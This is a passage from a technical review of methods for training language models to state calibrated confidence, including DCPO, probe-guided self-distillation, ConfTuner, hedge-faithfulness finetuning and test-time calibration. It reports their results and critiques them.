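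On five mathematics tests, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128. RLCR reached 56.5% and 0.139, so the main difference was in accuracy. RLCR was 3.9 points less accurate than training on correctness alone (60.4%), but only 0.9 points less accurate when the prompt for that baseline also asked for a confidence (57.4%). Better evidence that the separation helps is that removing it from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258.

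DCPO's confidence reward is flawed because it uses absolute error, which isn't a proper scoring rule. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the model gets a question right 70% of the time but can't tell which attempts succeed. The target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. The model minimises its expected error by always stating 0.85, which is 15 points too high. Ma and colleagues prove that the best confidence equals the model's accuracy, but their proof assumes a strictly proper scoring rule. Using only the group share should remove the distortion, but in practice it gave a worse ECE (0.209) than using only single outcomes (0.138).

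### A failed experiment on Gemma

In supervised finetuning, which is simpler than reinforcement learning, researchers write the desired confidence into example responses and train the model to imitate them. The choice of examples can ruin the result, as Cacioli found with Gemma 3 4B, the small model that stated near-maximum confidence for almost every answer.

Cacioli registered the method and the criteria for success before collecting evaluation data. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli planned to keep only questions where the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it false answers.

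Training made the confidence ratings worse, lowering their AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. Accuracy also fell, from 57.2% to 49.6%, and the results met the registered rule for stopping. The ratings got worse because a filter had removed the questions Gemma usually got wrong from the training data. Gemma got 48% of the questions right every time and 36% wrong every time, so the filter also removed nearly all the low confidence targets. Almost every remaining example had "95%" as its target, and the model learned to write that.

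Cacioli then dropped the filter, a change that wasn't in the registered plan, and AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the gain came from the match between questions and targets. But nearly all the new ratings were either 5% or 95%, and both were too extreme. Answers rated 5% were right 22% of the time, and answers rated 95% were right 77% of the time. These figures give an ECE of about 0.17, which is far better than the original overconfidence of about 40 points.

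Accuracy on trivia was again about 7.5 points lower than before training. The filtered run lost just as much, so the false answers in the unfiltered examples probably didn't cause the drop. Accuracy on MMLU rose from 54% to 77%, but this is unlikely to reflect new knowledge. Training changed the format of the answers, each version needed its own parser, and only 66 of the control model's 498 responses could be scored.

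The targets are empirical accuracies, since counting right answers requires an answer key. Cacioli describes them as the model's self-consistency, but a model that repeats the same mistake ten times is perfectly self-consistent and gets a target of 5%.

### Teaching a model its probe's readings

Xi and colleagues use their correctness probe to write the targets. In their method, probe-guided self-distillation, the original reasoning model supplies the example responses, and a new model, the *student*, learns from them. It has four steps:

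1. The original model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, at a high sampling temperature that makes the responses more varied.
2. The probe reads the hidden state just before each answer and gives a probability *p*. The researchers overwrite the stated confidence with 100*p*, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 100. They also replace any confidence number in the chain of thought.
3. Another model, Gemma-4-31B, checks whether the wording still fits the new number. A response that says "definitely" beside a confidence of 35 fails. The researchers start with the responses whose readings are closest to the question's average and keep the first one with a perfect rating.
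4. They finetune the *base* model, the version from before instruction and reasoning training, on 10,000 of these responses.

In one example, the model was asked which British city was the first European City of Culture, and it answered York with a confidence of 85. The probe's reading was 0.665, so the method changed both mentions of 85 to 66. It corrects only the confidence, so the answer stayed York, although the right answer is Glasgow.

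For finetuning, they minimise

−Σ *w_t* log *P*(token *t* | earlier tokens),

which is the usual loss with a weight *w_t*. For Qwen3-14B, the weight is above 1 on the final confidence and 1 elsewhere, so that a few digits aren't lost among hundreds of reasoning tokens.

They compared several targets using the same procedure, and also trained a model with ConfTuner. These are the results for Qwen3-14B, with averages over the three datasets that played no part in training:

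| Target or method | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets | Brier, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Empirical accuracy | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 | 0.220 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 | 0.222 |
| ConfTuner | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 | 0.136 |
| Probe reading for each response | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 | 0.147 |
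| Average probe reading for each question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 | 0.141 |

Using each dataset's overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer would give a Brier score of about 0.175, and only the last three rows are better than that. Finetuning on the original numbers left the ECE on the other datasets at 0.522, which confirms that the improvement came from the new numbers. The student is less well calibrated than the probe, which had an average ECE of 0.056 on those datasets.

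Averaging the probe's readings across responses to the same question works slightly better than using a separate reading for each response. This makes sense because the probe is much better at recognising hard questions than at telling which of several answers is right. In Ministral-3-8B, averaging lowered ECE on the other datasets from 0.140 to 0.089.

#### ConfTuner ranks better but contradicts itself

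ConfTuner separates right from wrong answers better on the unfamiliar datasets and has the lowest Brier score there. Its ECE is slightly higher than the probe-trained student's, but this is a single run that started from a different version of the model, so the difference means little.

ConfTuner trains only the final number. About 22% of the trained model's responses also state a confidence in the chain of thought, and in 28.0% of those, that confidence differs from the final one by more than 20 points. In a typical case, the chain of thought ends with "maybe around 60%" and the final confidence is 20. Such gaps occur in 0.5% of the corresponding responses from the original model and 0.1% of those from the probe-trained student.

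Users are better off without such contradictions, but reasoning that is consistent with a number doesn't necessarily explain it. The original model wrote the argument for York when it stated 85, and the researchers changed the number to 66 without changing the argument. The student learns to write numbers that fit the tone of its reasoning, but not to give the reasons for them.

### Why do less accurate targets teach better?

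Empirical accuracy is a better estimate of how often the model is right than the probe's reading is, yet training on it produces a much worse student. To find out why, Xi and colleagues separated the targets' order from their values.

Suppose three questions have empirical accuracies of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and probe readings of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.5. A hybrid with the order of the accuracies and the values of the probe would assign 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The opposite hybrid would assign 1.0, 0 and 0.6. They trained students on both kinds of hybrid:

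| Order from | Values from | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | Correlation with training targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Accuracy | 0.096 | 0.228 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | Probe | 0.047 | 0.233 | 0.872 |
| Probe | Accuracy | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.903 |
| Probe | Probe | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.920 |

The probe's less extreme values help on TriviaQA but not elsewhere. Its order accounts for about 70% of the improvement on the other datasets.

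Xi and colleagues suggest that the student can learn the probe's order. The probe calculates its reading from a hidden state, so whatever distinguishes a 0.9 from a 0.3 is present in the model when it answers. Empirical accuracy also reflects differences that the hidden state doesn't encode. A student can memorise those for its training questions, but that doesn't help it with new ones. The last column fits this account, since students reproduced the probe-ordered targets more closely even on training questions.

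As we would expect on this account, most of the benefit also came from questions that the students almost never got right. These made up over half of the unfamiliar questions and accounted for 92% of the improvement in Brier score from switching to the probe's order. On these questions, the student trained on accuracy stated an average confidence of 29%, while the student trained with the probe's order and the accuracy values stated 18%. The student trained on accuracy had seen many targets near zero, but it missed them by an average of 27 percentage points even on its training questions.

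This is a good explanation, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The explanation assumes that the base model, from which the student starts, represents the relevant information in much the same way as the model the probe reads. The hidden states also may not need to be the model's own. A probe is a simple function fitted to thousands of answers, so it smooths out the peculiarities of individual questions, and smoother targets may be easier to learn whatever their source. Ashuach and colleagues found that another model's hidden states often predict correctness nearly as well as the model's own. Training a student on readings from another model's probe would test whether the source matters. If that student did equally well, the benefit would come from learning which questions are hard, which doesn't require self-knowledge.

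Probe targets also worked better on MMLU, where the probe-trained student had an ECE of 0.023, compared with 0.109 for the student trained on empirical accuracy. But the probe-trained student inherits the probe's failure to detect consistent errors. When it gave the same wrong answer in every ordering of the options, its stated confidence still averaged 69%.

### Training towards the model's own uncertainty

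None of the targets so far is a direct measure of internal confidence, apart from agreement among samples. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train hedges to match that agreement. For a sampled answer *i* out of *n*, the target is

*c_i* = 1 − (number of the other samples that contradict it) / (*n* − 1).

They sample ten answers to each question and convert each *c_i* into a hedge that people read as roughly that probability, such as "likely" for values from 0.55 to 0.70. Another model then rewrites the answer to include the hedge, and they train the original model on the rewritten answers. The method needs no answer key.

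On PopQA, training raised the faithfulness score cMFG from 0.52 to 0.78 for OLMo2 13B, from 0.53 to 0.79 for OLMo2 7B and from 0.52 to 0.71 for Tülu3 8B. The 13B model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two datasets it hadn't trained on. Simply asking these models to express uncertainty gave at most 0.60. Both trained OLMo2 models score slightly above 0.75, the most a model could get by using the same hedge for every answer, so their hedges must carry some information about their confidence.

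Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. In theory, the method shouldn't change how often the model gives each answer. If half the original answers name Elmo, so do half the training examples, with a hedge added. Eikema and colleagues compared samples from before and after training and found little change in the distribution of answers.

Faithful hedges can read oddly. One finetuned model answered a question about a film with "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." This accurately reports the model's low confidence in its guess, but a reader could take it as a denial.

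In *From Sampling to Cognition*, Li, He and colleagues try to combine accuracy and internal confidence in a training target for stated confidence. If all of a model's answers to a question are wrong, the target rises from 0 to at most 0.25 as the answers become more alike. If some are right, the target is the accuracy plus a bonus when the wrong answers vary. The reward is 1 − 2|*s* − target|, where *s* is the stated confidence, plus 0.25 for a right answer. Mistral-7B had an ECE of 7.8 points when trained this way, compared with 14.8 when the target was accuracy alone. Llama-3-8B had an ECE of 7.5 points, compared with 10.2.

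The target is a compromise between the model's internal confidence and its accuracy, and it matches neither. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times, its internal confidence is 1 and its accuracy is 0, but the target is 0.25. If it gives one right answer and nine different wrong ones, the target is about 0.31, roughly three times its accuracy of 0.1.

#### Training while the model is in use

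Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, keep training the model as new questions arrive, again without an answer key. Their target comes from the probability of "True" when the original, frozen model judges whether an answer is correct. Models tend to agree with whatever answer they see, so the researchers compare the model's answer *A* with several alternatives:

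*t* = exp(*P*(True | *A*)/τ) / Σ exp(*P*(True | *x*)/τ),

where the sum covers *A* and the alternatives, and τ is a constant chosen for each model family. They then train the stated confidence towards *s* + 0.5 × (*t* − *s*), after limiting the difference *t* − *s* to 0.15 in either direction. A model that states 0.90 when *t* is 0.30 therefore gets a target of 0.825. The small steps limit the damage from a bad estimate.

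When a statistical test detects a shift in the kind of question, the model trains for 50 questions, skipping those where *s* and *t* already roughly agree. It trains on only 6% to 26% of all questions. Across four small models, ECE fell by 56% to 78%. For Llama 3.2-3B, it fell from 0.170 to 0.050, slightly below the target's ECE of 0.065.

Training may simply lower most of the model's ratings by a suitable amount. That is a simpler explanation than Hedna and colleagues' conclusion that the model generalises beyond its training signal. The formula as printed limits how high the target can go, because *P*(True) can't exceed 1. With four alternatives and a τ of 0.7, the setting for this model, the target can't exceed 0.51 even when the model is sure that its own answer is right and all the others are wrong. Training on this target will correct overconfidence on hard questions, but it can't teach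 a model to state 90% confidence in any answer.

### The new model's state or the old one's?

Training also changes the model whose uncertainty the stated confidence is supposed to report. Xi and colleagues train a student on readings of the original model's hidden states, and Hedna and colleagues always take their targets from the frozen original. After training, a model's stated confidence could match its own current uncertainty, or it could reproduce what a probe would have read in the original model.

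Xi and colleagues checked how closely the student's stated confidence followed the probe's readings of the original model. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the original model's stated confidence. The student has learned its targets, but both possibilities predict this. Xi and colleagues didn't fit a new probe to the student's own hidden states.

Sarfati and colleagues did fit a new probe to the calibrated Qwen3-8B mentioned earlier, which they had trained with DCPO. The probe ranked answers better than the model's token probabilities or stated confidence, so the trained model's hidden states held information about correctness that its stated confidence didn't fully convey. However, they compared the probe and the stated confidence with correctness, not with a probe of the model before training.

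Eikema and colleagues compared hedges with the *finetuned* model's samples, which is the right comparison for faithfulness. But they designed their method to leave the distribution of answers unchanged. If the original and finetuned models are equally unsure about every question, hedges that match one model's uncertainty will also match the other's.

Reinforcement learning has an advantage here because RLCR and DCPO grade the current model's answers throughout training, so the stated confidence is adjusted as the model improves. When Ma and colleagues trained confidence on responses that didn't come from the current model, ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.223. Once training stops, however, nothing adjusts the stated confidence to account for later changes to the model.

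To tell the two possibilities apart, researchers need questions on which the old and new models differ. They could fit a new probe to the student, using the correctness of the student's answers and hidden states from before it writes any confidence, and then estimate

*s* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × (new probe's reading) + *b*₂ × (old probe's reading).

*b*₁ should be close to 0 if the student merely copies, and *b*₂ should be close to 0 if it reports its current state. Xi and colleagues already have 51 suitable questions among their 1,000 from TriviaQA. On these, the right answer appeared in only some of the original model's ten chains of thought but in all ten of the student's. A student that reports its own state should be more confident on these questions than the old readings imply. Some of the 51 improvements will be due to luck, so the researchers would need fresh samples to measure the change.

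A stronger test would create the difference deliberately, as in the earlier example of obscure biographies. Researchers could teach the trained student new facts about some obscure people, but not others who are equally obscure, using plain text that never mentions confidence. A student that reports its own state should become more confident about the first group only. If its stated confidence stays low for both groups, it has learned which questions were hard for its predecessor.
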